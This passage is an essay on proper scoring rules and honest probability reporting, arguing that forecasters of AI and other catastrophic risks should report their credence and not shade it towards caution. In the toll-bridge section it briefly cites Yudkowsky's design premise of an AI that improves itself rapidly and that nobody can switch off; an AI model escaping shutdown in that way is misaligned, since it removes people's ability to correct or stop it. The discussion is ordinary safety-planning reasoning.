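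loss if the event happens = ∫ (1 − c)w(c) dc, from c = r to 1

loss if it does not = ∫ c·w(c) dc, from c = 0 to r.

Honesty is best whatever weights the organizers choose, because it is best for each person separately. The rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has positive weight. In 1989 Mark Schervish proved the most general version of the converse, that essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of this kind. Buja and colleagues trace earlier versions to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Savage in 1971.

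Weighting all thresholds equally, with w(c) = 1, gives half the Brier score. The loss is (1 − r)²/2 if the event happens and r²/2 if it doesn't. Reporting 10% at a credence of q = 2% adds an expected loss of 0.0032, the integral of c − q over thresholds from 2% to 10%. This is half of the 0.0064 found earlier.

On the graph in the last section, w(c) measures how sharply the convex curve bends at c, so it is zero wherever the curve is straight. The curve for the logarithmic score bends most near its ends, and its weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). This is about 51 at a threshold of 2% but only 4 at 50%, so the logarithmic score gives much more weight than the Brier score does to people who act on small probabilities.

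### Charging more for understatement

People have low thresholds when a miss is far worse for them than a false alarm. At a threshold of 1%, a miss is 99 times as bad. If the tournament organizers want scores that suit a catastrophe, they can give these people more weight, for instance by using w(c) = 1/c, which counts someone with a threshold of 1% fifty times as much as someone with a threshold of 50%.

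The two integrals are easy to work out. If nothing happens the forecaster loses r, and if the event happens she loses r − 1 − ln r. Elliott and colleagues include this rule in their list of proper scores. At a report of 2% the losses are 0.02 and 2.93, so the penalty for a miss is severe. Her expected loss is

(1 − q)r + q(r − 1 − ln r) = r − q ln r − q.

The derivative is 1 − q/r, which is negative when r is below q, zero at r = q and positive above it, so the best report is the credence q.

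The next table shows how much a forecaster with a credence of 2% would add to her expected loss by misreporting it as 0.2% or 3.8%, which are equally far from 2%.

| Scoring rule | Reporting 0.2% | Reporting 3.8% | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | +0.0003 | +0.0003 | 2% |
| Brier score, loss multiplied by 10 if the event happens | +0.0067 | −0.0060 | 17% |
| Proper rule with weight 1/c | +0.0281 | +0.0052 | 2% |

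Under the multiplied Brier score, the forecaster improves her expected score by overstating the risk. Under the rule with weight 1/c, overstating the risk worsens her expected score, and understating it by the same amount worsens it more than five times as much. High stakes change the penalty for each error under this rule, but the honest report still gives the best expected score.

Whether overstatement or understatement is penalized more depends on how one measures the size of the error. Under the 1/c rule, doubling a credence of 2% to 4% adds 0.0061 to the expected penalty, while halving it to 1% adds 0.0039. Organizers who think about small risks in multiples might be surprised that the rule they chose penalizes understatement less than overstatement by the same factor.

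When c is small, the logarithmic score's weight, 1/(c(1 − c)), is almost the same as 1/c. At a threshold of 2%, the logarithmic weight is 51 and 1/c is 50. For an event that everyone thinks unlikely, a site such as Metaculus that uses the logarithmic score therefore already penalizes errors in nearly the same way as the rule with weight 1/c. The two rules differ for likely events. At a threshold of 98%, the logarithmic weight is 51 again, while 1/c is about 1.

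### When the weights matter

The choice among strictly proper rules matters when forecasts are wrong, because the weights then determine which errors the score punishes most.

The choice between proper rules matters most clearly in fitting statistical models. A model with a fixed shape may be unable to give the right probability everywhere, so fitting it means deciding where to accept errors. Elliott and colleagues found that, with enough data, all strictly proper rules lead to the same probabilities if the model has the right shape. When they fitted models of the wrong shape to simulated data, different rules usually led to different probabilities and sometimes to different decisions. In one simulation, replacing the logarithmic score with another symmetric rule such as the Brier score changed the decision in up to 17.5% of cases for some thresholds. They argue that symmetric weights may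 not suit disasters, and give the example of a country deciding whether to admit plants or animals that could become invasive. Consumers would suffer most if a dangerous import were wrongly admitted, and importers if a safe one were wrongly blocked, so choosing the weights means choosing whose losses count.

Buja and colleagues call this "tailoring" a rule to a decision. They use a family of weights, proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), which can put most of the weight around whichever threshold matters. They tested it on medical records from 724 Pima women, some of whom had diabetes. They split the records at random 400 times, fitted an ordinary logistic regression on half of the splits and a version tailored to thresholds near 90% on the other half, and compared the losses from the resulting decisions. The tailored version was clearly better at a threshold of 95%, better with borderline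 significance at 90%, and slightly worse at 50%. The gain is modest, and a 95% threshold suits someone who worries more about false alarms than missed cases. For a catastrophe, the weight would have to go on low thresholds, where there is less data to fit because the events are rare.

Familiar proper scores have asymmetries that most of their users never chose. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, study forecasts of whole distributions, such as the number of Covid-19 deaths next week. For a bell-shaped distribution, the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast less for being too wide than for being too narrow, while the continuous ranked probability score does the opposite. These asymmetries affected the rankings in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams. One team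 ranked sixth under the logarithmic score and second under the continuous ranked probability score.

Buchweitz and colleagues also write that a proper score is formally guaranteed to encourage honesty only if the forecaster knows the true distribution for certain, which she rarely does. But propriety as defined here takes the expectation under her own credence, so being unsure of the true chance gives her no reason to lean towards the error with the smaller penalty. Suppose she thinks the true chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Under the 1/c rule, her expected loss from reporting r is r − 0.01 ln r − 0.01 in the first case and r − 0.03 ln r − 0.03 in the second. The average of the two is r − 0.02 ln r − 0.02, which is lowest when she reports 2%, her credence. Their warning does apply to a forecaster who expects conditions to change after her model was fitted but submits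 its output anyway. That output isn't her credence, so correcting it wouldn't count as shading.

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, uses "asymmetric" in yet another sense. He calls a rule symmetric if a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects her worst score at a probability of one half. This definition does not depend on the stakes of the event or the costs of misses and false alarms. The Brier score is symmetric in this sense, since a forecaster who honestly reports a probability q expects a loss of q(1 − q), which peaks at 50%. As a result, someone who forecasts rain in a desert gets better scores than an equally skilled colleague in a wet city, because desert rain is easy to rule out. Winkler developed a family of asymmetric proper rules meant to measure skill better and to make scores from different situations more comparable, and he applied a quadratic one to a large set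 of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

Some clinical researchers had objected that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would use. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) answer by averaging over a limited range. If doctors agree that a miss is between 5 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant thresholds run from about 1% to 17%, and the score can ignore the rest. When a forecaster's credence is within that range, only an honest report gets the best expected score. Outside it, the score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster with a credence of 30% would get the same expected score for any report above 17%, because every doctor would treat the patient anyway.

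A companion paper, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), addresses the further problem that a disease may be more common where doctors use a model than where its developers trained it. It averages a version of the logarithmic score over a range of possible disease rates, while requiring the model's outputs to remain usable as probabilities. Its correction for a known change in the disease rate also multiplies the odds. Suppose 1% of the patients in the training data had the disease, but 10% of patients at the hospital using the model have it. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds for every patient should rise elevenfold, and a patient whom the model rated at 2% should now get 18%. This is almost the 17% that the tenfold penalty produced, but here it is honest to report the higher number because the patient really is more likely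 to be ill.

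## Where caution belongs: in the choice of action

Forecasters should not shift a probability towards safety, though people often ask them for answers that lean that way. Such a shift is right for a single estimate of a quantity, or for a plain yes or no, when one error is worse than the other. Anyone used to giving those answers may well make the mistake of adjusting probabilities too.

### Forecasts that should move with the stakes

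Before a storm, a hospital has to buy fuel for its generator. The forecaster thinks the power cut is equally likely to last any length up to 110 hours. The manager wants a single number and will buy exactly that many hours of fuel. An hour without power costs the hospital ten times as much as an hour's worth of unused fuel.

Adding an hour to the figure saves ten units if the power cut outlasts it and wastes one unit if the power comes back sooner. The forecaster should keep adding hours until the chance of a longer power cut has fallen to 1 in 11, which happens at 100 hours. If the two errors are equally bad, she should say 55 hours.

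Her figure of 100 hours is advice about how much fuel to buy. She thinks there is a ten in eleven chance that the power cut will be shorter than that. If the manager asked instead for the probability that it will last more than 72 hours, she should say 35%, whatever the fuel costs.

The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no call. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, "yes" is the better call when the forecaster's credence is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a credence of 10% she should call "yes", even though she thinks the event probably won't happen. If both errors are equally bad, she should call "yes" only above 50%. How bad each error is affects the threshold, but it is no reason for her to change her credence.

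In both examples the forecaster makes part of the user's decision for him. That works if she has one user and knows his costs. When she reports a probability, she leaves that part to the user, who can weigh the probability against his own costs. If she raises a 2% probability to 10% because a miss would be terrible, she is treating it like a yes-or-no call.

### What shading costs the user

A user can pay 5 for complete protection against an event that would otherwise cost him 100. If the event has probability q, his expected loss without protection is 100q, so he should buy protection if q is above 5%. This threshold already accounts for the size of the harm. If he stood to lose 1,000, the threshold would be 0.5%, and he should protect himself against a 2% risk. The threshold also depends on how well the protection works. If it averted only 40% of the loss of 100, he should buy it only if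 q is above 12.5%.

The forecaster's credence is 2%, and the user can pay 5 for protection against a loss of 100. If she reports 2%, his expected loss without protection is 2, so he doesn't buy it. If she reports 17%, the best report under a tenfold penalty for misses, he calculates an expected loss of 17 and buys it. Given her credence, he has paid 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2. Over a hundred such occasions, he would pay 500 to avoid about two losses, worth 200 in total.

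The next table shows what happens to users who can all buy protection for 5 but have different amounts to lose.

| Loss if unprotected | Action threshold | Told 2% | Told 17% | Expected waste from shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | Waits | Waits | 0 |
| 50 | 10% | Waits | Pays | 4 |
| 100 | 5% | Waits | Pays | 3 |
| 200 | 2.5% | Waits | Pays | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | Pays | Pays | 0 |

As with the storm forecast for the coastal town, shading the report changes decisions only for users whose thresholds for acting lie between the forecaster's credence and the reported probability, and it makes all of them worse off.

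The problem gets worse if users add their own safety margin. The user who stands to lose 20 might multiply the odds of any danger by ten before comparing the result with his threshold. If the forecaster reports 2%, he adjusts it to 17%, which is below his threshold of 25%, and he waits. If she has already made the same adjustment, he turns her 17% into 67% and pays 5 to avert an expected loss of 0.4. If an analyst, her head of department and a minister each apply a tenfold margin, a credence of 2% becomes 17%, then 67%, then 95%. Each may think the margin is modest, and the minister can't tell from the figure he receives that two others have already added one.

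The user might have a good reason for his margin. If his loss of 20 leaves out injuries, or the trust he would lose if caught unprepared, he should add those to the loss. If the full loss is 300, his threshold falls to 1.7%, and he should buy protection when the honest probability is 2%. His colleagues can then check whether 300 is reasonable, which they couldn't do if he had included the same concern in the probability.

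### No direction is always safe

Raising the probability of a disaster seems cautious for a user deciding whether to protect himself, but other users of the same forecast may need caution in the opposite direction. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with a toll bridge in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a proposal for designing benevolent AI. Someone making a conservative estimate of the bridge's revenue would assume half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer would assume ten times that expected amount, with most people driving fifteen-ton trucks.

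If the forecaster expects 10,000 vehicles a day, the lender should plan for 5,000 and the engineer for 100,000. No single "conservative" forecast can serve both. If the lender receives the engineer's figure, he will count on twenty times as much traffic as he should. If the engineer receives the lender's figure and applies her own factor of ten, she will build for 50,000 vehicles, half of what she intended. Both can work from the honest figure of 10,000, and they could do better with the forecaster's probabilities for different levels of traffic.

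Yudkowsky applied the bridge example to AI. A forecaster sounds conservative if he assumes that AI will improve slowly and that people will always be able to switch it off. But someone designing a safe AI system should prepare for one that improves itself within weeks or hours and that nobody can switch off. A design that is safe in the harder case will probably be safe in the easier one, as a bridge built for tanks can also carry a minivan. Yudkowsky wrote that the choice of which scenarios to prepare for should depend on "the relative stakes and not just the relative probabilities". He also thought the harder case was more likely, but he presented that as a separate claim. He warned that designers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve, a drawback they can weigh when they choose a design.

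The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* applies the toll-bridge passage to machine-learning researchers. It argues that some of them play down extreme outcomes because they see themselves as conservative predictors, whereas a conservative decision maker would refuse to gamble on AI having only modest effects. Trying to be conservative can therefore lead people answering AI surveys to report either a lower or a higher probability. If two respondents with a credence of 2% both tried to be conservative, one might write 0.5% and the other 10%.

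A commenter on the post replied that forecasters can have real reasons to predict modest effects, such as the fact that no existential catastrophe has happened before. A forecaster persuaded by such a reason should lower her credence, so her lower report isn't shading.

People also lower probabilities when they feel unsure of them. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014) describes an investor who will make $100 if a business goes public. His best guess is that the probability is 60%, but he writes 50% "to be conservative". Someone who had bet against the business going public would have to raise the same guess to be conservative, so the adjustment depends on which side of the bet a person is on.

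Karnofsky rejects moving probabilities in either direction to express low confidence. His example is a claim that a donation will save the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ future lives. A donor who doesn't feel confident enough to give the claim a probability below one in a million will calculate that the donation saves 10⁴⁴ lives on average, so his confusion has produced an overwhelming case for giving. Karnofsky adds that such minimum probabilities are hard to reconcile with the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't sum to more than one. If a forecaster refused to go below 10% for any disaster, eleven mutually exclusive disasters would have a total probability of at least 110%.

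He proposes giving less weight to an estimate of an action's expected value if the model behind it is shaky. He is tentative about his formula for this, and says the model may be badly flawed. But right or wrong, the formula adjusts the assessment of the action and doesn't require anyone to misstate a probability.

### Inflating the probability or inflating the harm

Someone might object that the difference between a higher probability and a greater harm doesn't matter in practice, because choices depend on the probability multiplied by the harm. A 20% chance of losing 100 and a 2% chance of losing 1,000 both have an expected loss of 20, so a user should pay up to 20 for protection against either. If the true probability is 2% and the user puts his loss at 100 when he would really lose 1,000, a forecaster who reports 20% will lead him to the right decision.

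The objection is correct for one fixed decision. Anyone who sees the user buy protection can't tell whether he was thinking of a likely small loss or an unlikely large one. Treating these as equivalent becomes harder when new evidence arrives or when somebody else uses the same probability.

*Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?*, another forum post, tests the idea on a startup with a 10% chance of making $9 billion. Its founder would feel more comfortable if he thought of it as a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Both versions have an expected profit of $900 million, so if somebody offers him $1.2 billion for the startup, he should sell under either one.

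Before he signs, he gets evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail, which doubles the odds of success. The true probability rises from 10% to 18%, and the expected profit becomes $1.64 billion, so he should now refuse the offer. The inflated probability rises only from 90% to 95%, so if he relies on it, his expected profit is $0.95 billion and he sells. To reach the right expected profit, he would need a probability of 164%, which is impossible.

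A more careful version still works after new evidence arrives. It multiplies the odds by ten and divides by ten every amount that the user would pay or lose if the event happened. In the earlier example, the credence rises from 2% to 17% and the loss falls from 100 to 10. Protection now costs 0.5 if the event happens and still costs 5 if it doesn't. The expected cost falls from 2 to 1.69 for waiting and from 5 to 4.24 for buying protection. The two costs stay in the same proportion, so waiting is still the better choice. New evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor with or without the conversion, so both calculations still lead to the same choice.

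Raising the probability and reducing the harm by the same factor leaves the user's decision unchanged, so this equivalence gives nobody a reason to shade the probability. If a forecaster raises the probability tenfold and leaves the harm alone, the effect on the user's decision is the same as if she had told him the harm was ten times greater. It would be better to tell him that directly, because he may know more about his own losses than she does.

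The forecaster also can't choose one inflated number that suits all her users. In the objection's example, a second user may already know that he would lose 1,000. If she reports 20% to correct the first user's mistake, the second will be willing to pay up to 200 for protection worth 20. She could instead report 2% and tell the first user that he has left something out of his losses, which would help him without misleading the second.

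People also use the probability for decisions that don't depend on the harm. Someone who acted on 17% would pay up to 17 for a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens, although he believes the ticket is worth 2. The inflation also spreads to connected events. If an AI catastrophe would certainly cause a month-long power cut, then a 17% chance of the catastrophe implies at least a 17% chance of the power cut. A family deciding whether to buy a generator would then overestimate the risk of a power cut, even if they had never thought about AI.

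*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* gives a different reason not to worry about the exact probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, or "P(doom)". The post argues that anything above 1% is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers seem to fall below that. It also argues that people should try as many safety projects as possible, whether the probability is 1% or 99%. If this is right, raising the reported probability from 2% to 17% would do little harm.

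The argument works for decisions whose thresholds are below 2% or above 17%. A cheap research project that might avert a catastrophe could be worth funding at either probability. But a commenter who works on setting priorities replied that he would rather have robust, credible values for this probability than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. He said that organizations need these values to set budgets, and that they can even determine whether an intervention does good or harm.

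Suppose that delaying an AI system would halve the risk of it causing a catastrophe, but would add 4 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad one from a less careful rival. If the original risk is 2%, the delay removes 1 point and adds 4, so it makes things worse. If it is 17%, the delay removes 8.5 points and adds 4, so it helps. A forecaster who raises a 2% estimate to 17% for safety's sake would therefore be recommending the more dangerous option.

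### Should scientists weigh the costs of error?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about a closely related question, whether scientists should consider the consequences of error when they accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that they can't leave this to other people, because accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

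Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He was most interested in whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

Rudner is right about yes-or-no decisions, as the threshold of 1/11 shows. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't have to make such decisions. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child should demand more confidence in the vaccine than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus doesn't specify who will receive it, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once for everybody can't apply both standards.

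"Erring on the side of safety" often means applying the strictest user's standard to everyone. Jeffrey objected that this would be wrong for every user with less at stake. If the chance of contamination is 1%, a vet who would accept up to 5% should use the vaccine, while a doctor who would accept only 0.1% for a child should reject it. If the scientist reports 9% instead of 1% to protect the child, the doctor still rejects the vaccine, but the vet now throws away a batch he should have used. Jeffrey proposed giving both the same probability and letting each make his own decision.

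Users can then act on very small probabilities without anyone raising them. Jeffrey finds an example in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends the search for knowledge against the worry that it can't succeed. On Jeffrey's reading, Socrates concedes that success may be improbable but argues that knowledge is valuable enough to justify the search. If knowledge is worth 1,000 and the effort saved by not searching is worth 1, searching is rational even when the probability of success is as low as 0.001.

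Jeffrey also discussed a much more cautious rule, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. Wald had shown that, under weak conditions, this amounts to maximizing expected value with the least favourable probabilities. Jeffrey objected that each user of the rule acts as if the world were the worst possible one for him, which would require nature to be very sensitive to human likes and dislikes. He accepted that maximum caution might sometimes be the right way to act, but said that nobody had explained when. Someone who adopts minimax as a policy doesn't have to believe the least favourable probabilities, so she shouldn't report them as her credences.

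Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p. She must still decide whether her evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of probability, and it didn't resemble familiar science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations without giving their probabilities.

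Jeffrey's answer is incomplete for a survey respondent. She may be able to have a credence without accepting any further hypothesis about it, but she must choose what to write, and a wrong choice has bad consequences. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the number with the best expected score is her credence. So we can accept Rudner's point that stating a probability is a decision with consequences and still conclude that she should state her credence, provided the score is all she gains or loses by the report.

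Later philosophers developed Rudner's reply. *Acceptance, values, and probability* (2015) argues that scientists also accept or reject the probabilities they use in calculations, so value judgments can influence which probability models they choose. According to the explanation of this argument in *Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg, 2017), people often lack precise degrees of belief and have to decide how to represent them, for instance with a bell-shaped or a flat distribution. If two choices seem equally reasonable but would lead to different probabilities, a scientist might prefer the one whose errors would do less damage.

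Parker and Winsberg also discuss a case from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which a scientist studies whether a chemical causes cancer. He classifies ambiguous tumours as malignant because wrongly declaring the chemical safe would be worse than wrongly declaring it dangerous. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the scientist should account for this when he calculates the final probability, by treating his count of malignant tumours as weaker evidence of danger. This removes the caution from the probability, just as a reader who knows the odds multiplier can recover a credence from a shaded report.

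Parker and Winsberg's own argument is harder to answer in this way. Scientists often estimate probabilities with computer models, which they build to be accurate about the things people care about most. A weather service, for example, may prioritize rainfall and surface temperature in its own country. With other priorities, it would have built a somewhat different model and got somewhat different probabilities from the same background knowledge. Scientists often can't correct for this because they can't work out what the probabilities would have been without the model's simplifications.

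This is a good reason to doubt that anyone's credences are completely free of values. It doesn't support shading, because the influence comes in before the forecaster forms her credence. The priorities behind a model may make her credence 2% where another model would have made it 3%, but if she believes 2% after considering this, she should report 2%. The influence also doesn't reliably lead to caution. It comes from wanting accuracy about some quantities more than others, which Parker and Winsberg distinguish from preferring one kind of error to another.

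Rudner's argument has more force when scientists can't report a probability at all. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalizing his assumption about how they must communicate their results. If an adviser has to tick "low", "medium" or "high", and her credence lies on the border between two boxes, ticking one is much like making a yes-or-no call, and she has to consider which error would be worse. The best remedy is a form that lets her write the number. Failing that, the boxes should at least have numerical limits, such as "low: below 5%", so that she has to make this judgment only when her credence is close to a limit.

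*Individual values and inductive risk* renews the defence of Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a probability-based model of belief is a suitable alternative to the one scientists currently use.

### Treating a model as dangerous

AI companies can be cautious about a new system without claiming that it is probably dangerous. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI treats the model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution. "High" is a level in the company's safety framework. The designation determines how OpenAI will handle the model, and it doesn't give the probability that the model is that capable.

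Jeffrey quoted the statistician Bruno de Finetti as saying that people who speak of "accepting" a hypothesis are really choosing an action, and that it may be the action they would choose if they knew the hypothesis was true. In the same way, a company that treats a model as "High" applies the safeguards it would apply if it knew the model was at that level, even if it thinks the model probably isn't.

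Suppose the safeguards cost a company 5, and releasing a highly capable model without them would cost it 100. The company should apply the safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that the model is highly capable is above 5%. It would designate the model "High" with a credence of 6% or 90%, so an outsider can't work out the credence from the designation. If a survey asks an employee with a credence of 20% how likely it is that the model is highly capable, she should write 20%, even if she helped decide to treat the model as "High".

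Forecasting tournaments need to distinguish a company's precautionary designation of a model from the model's actual capability when they write their questions. A forecaster who knows that the company is cautious might assign 95% to "Will the company treat its next model as High?" and 20% to "Will its next model be highly capable?" If the organizers used the designation to settle the second question, she would expect her best score from reporting 95%, and readers would mistake her forecast of the company's decision for a forecast of the model's abilities.

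## When the forecaster has a range of probabilities and not one number

A survey respondent might be willing to say only that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between one in a million and 1%. The form accepts only one number, so she has to pick one, and it may seem reasonable to pick a cautious one.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is one of several reasons forecasters might overstate the risk. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset, while one who gives 1% to something that never happens loses very little. Nobody has a precise estimate of AI risk, they write, so these unequal penalties make it rational to report the higher end of one's range.

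If they are right, a strictly proper score gives people an incentive to overstate small risks even when they care only about their score. The earlier proof would then apply only to forecasters with exact credences, and few people have an exact credence about AI.

### The mean of the range

An earlier example showed, for one scoring rule, that a forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 3% should report 2%. The same averaging works for any range and any rule. If she knew that the chance was p, her expected loss from reporting r would be

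p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

Averaging this over her range, with each p weighted by how plausible she finds it, only replaces p with its mean, m:

m · S(r, 1) + (1 − m) · S(r, 0).

A forecaster whose range of probabilities has mean m expects the same loss from any report as a forecaster with a definite credence of m. The best report under any strictly proper rule is therefore m, however wide the range is. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) state this result for the Brier score in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*. Three children's heart specialists had given them nearly a thousand probabilities as ranges, and they used the result to justify scoring the midpoints.

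Suppose the forecaster spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1%. Each tenfold step gets a quarter of her belief, so she thinks the chance is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between one in a million and one in 100,000. Her median is 0.01%, and her mean is (0.01 − 0.000001)/ln 10,000, or about 0.11%. The table shows how far each report raises her expected loss above the lowest possible.

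| Report | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (median) | +0.0016 | +0.000001 |
| 0.11% (mean) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% (top of the range) | +0.0065 | +0.000079 |

Reporting the top of the range is the worst of the three choices under both scores. The forecaster's best report is 0.11% under both, even though the Brier score penalizes equal errors equally, so unequal penalties did not raise her report.

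Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the unequal logarithmic penalties with a die roll. Someone forecasting whether it will land on six loses 0.54 on average by reporting 5% and 0.51 by reporting 30%, although the two reports are almost equally far from the true chance of 17%. Reporting 17% gives a smaller average loss of 0.45.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that a proper score rewards reporting the mean of the forecaster's distribution. Part of their argument still holds, because the mean of a range like hers is high. The quarter of her belief that lies between 0.1% and 1% accounts for 90% of the mean, and about three-quarters of her belief lies below the 0.11% she reports. A reader who takes that figure for her typical guess will think she is more worried than she is.

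Her report is higher than her median because her range is skewed, with a long tail of larger chances. If her belief were spread evenly between 1% and 3% on an ordinary scale, the mean and the median would both be 2%. For an event that is almost certain, the skew usually runs the other way. If she forecasts that there will be no catastrophe, her median is 99.99% and her mean is 99.89%. None of these calculations use the harm the event would do, so she should report the same 0.11% for a harmless event about which she was equally unsure.

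### Which number is her belief?

In the same footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". They have a point about ordinary speech, since someone who says "probably about one in ten thousand, but it could be a lot more" has given her median. The mean also depends heavily on the top of her range, which may be the part she knows least about. If she raised the top from 1% to 10%, the mean would rise from 0.11% to 0.87%, but the median only from 0.01% to 0.03%.

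The median has the opposite weakness. If she extended the bottom of the range from one in a million to one in a billion, the median would fall from 0.01% to 0.0003%, while the mean would fall only from 0.11% to 0.06%. It would be odd for her answer to a question about catastrophe to depend so much on which negligible probability she puts at the bottom of the range.

Medians can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose she is certain that exactly one of three companies will win a contract. One has a 98% chance and the other two have 1% each, but she has no idea which is the favorite. For each company, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the right figure is 1%, so her median is 1%. Her three medians add up to 3%, although one of the companies is sure to win. Her mean for each company is one-third, so the means add up to 100%.

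The mean also gives the frequency she should expect. If she held the same skewed belief about each of 100,000 unrelated dangers, she should expect about 109 of them to occur. Someone who relied on her median would prepare for ten. A planner estimating the expected number of deaths needs the mean for the same reason.

Her credence is therefore 0.11%. The median is instead the chance she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She can give it in a comment beside her report to help readers see how skewed her range is.

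### Doubting the argument behind an estimate

Wide ranges often come from doubt about a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the reader's own probability should be

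P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

In their example, the reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe if it is. The second term is therefore one in a million, and her total credence in a catastrophe is slightly higher. This is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

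This raises the estimate legitimately, because there is evidence that arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. A particle collider at Brookhaven ran for five years with a safety argument that used the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion a year, so finding a flaw in an argument doesn't always mean the danger was greater than people thought.

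The study by Spiegelhalter and colleagues is a more direct test. Doctors had in effect given 3,210 possible findings a probability of 0%, and 74 of those findings, or about 2%, turned up in the records of 200 babies. The researchers proposed reading every "0%" as "0 to 4%". Some of the errors may have come from the records, since the doctors had in mind what a specialist would see, but the findings were reported by telephone. Either way, the researchers proposed raising the zeros because of how often they had proved wrong, and that reason applied equally to serious and trivial findings.

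The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose an argument implies a 95% chance of an AI catastrophe, but a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument fails. If she would put the danger at 5% in that case, her credence should be 77%. A forecaster can use this symmetry to check her motives by asking whether doubts about a calculation would also make her raise a one-in-a-billion chance of something delightful. If she raises only the chances of frightening events, she is probably responding to the harm.

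The size of the harm affects only how much checking is worthwhile. Ord and colleagues write that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves investigation, but the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If the reader had put it at one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, her credence would have been about one in 90 million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts adjusted this way must be guesses, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. They may be right, but a guess can still be an honest credence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to this kind of worry by arguing that people who manage risks have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is also a choice.

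*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to draw on.

### Reporting the range itself

A form could include a field for the range as well as the number, and users would often benefit. Suppose protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so a user should buy it if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. At 0.11%, buying is only slightly better than not buying. If the forecaster is sure of the 0.11%, further study would not help the user decide. If her belief is spread from one in a million to 1%, there is a 75% chance that a perfect study would show the user he could do without protection, and he should be willing to pay up to 0.64 for the study.

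It is hard to reward a forecaster for reporting an honest range. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the probability is 0.11%, and another has a wide range with a mean of 0.11%. Both expect the same score from any given report, so no score based on the outcome can make each of them strictly prefer her own honest report. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove related results for forecasters who report a distribution over possible chances. They conclude that there seems to be no reasonable loss function that rewards honest reporting, though they admit that their conditions don't cover every case. They think the most likely explanation is that the forecaster describes her uncertainty about a chance, while the scorer observes only whether the event happened.

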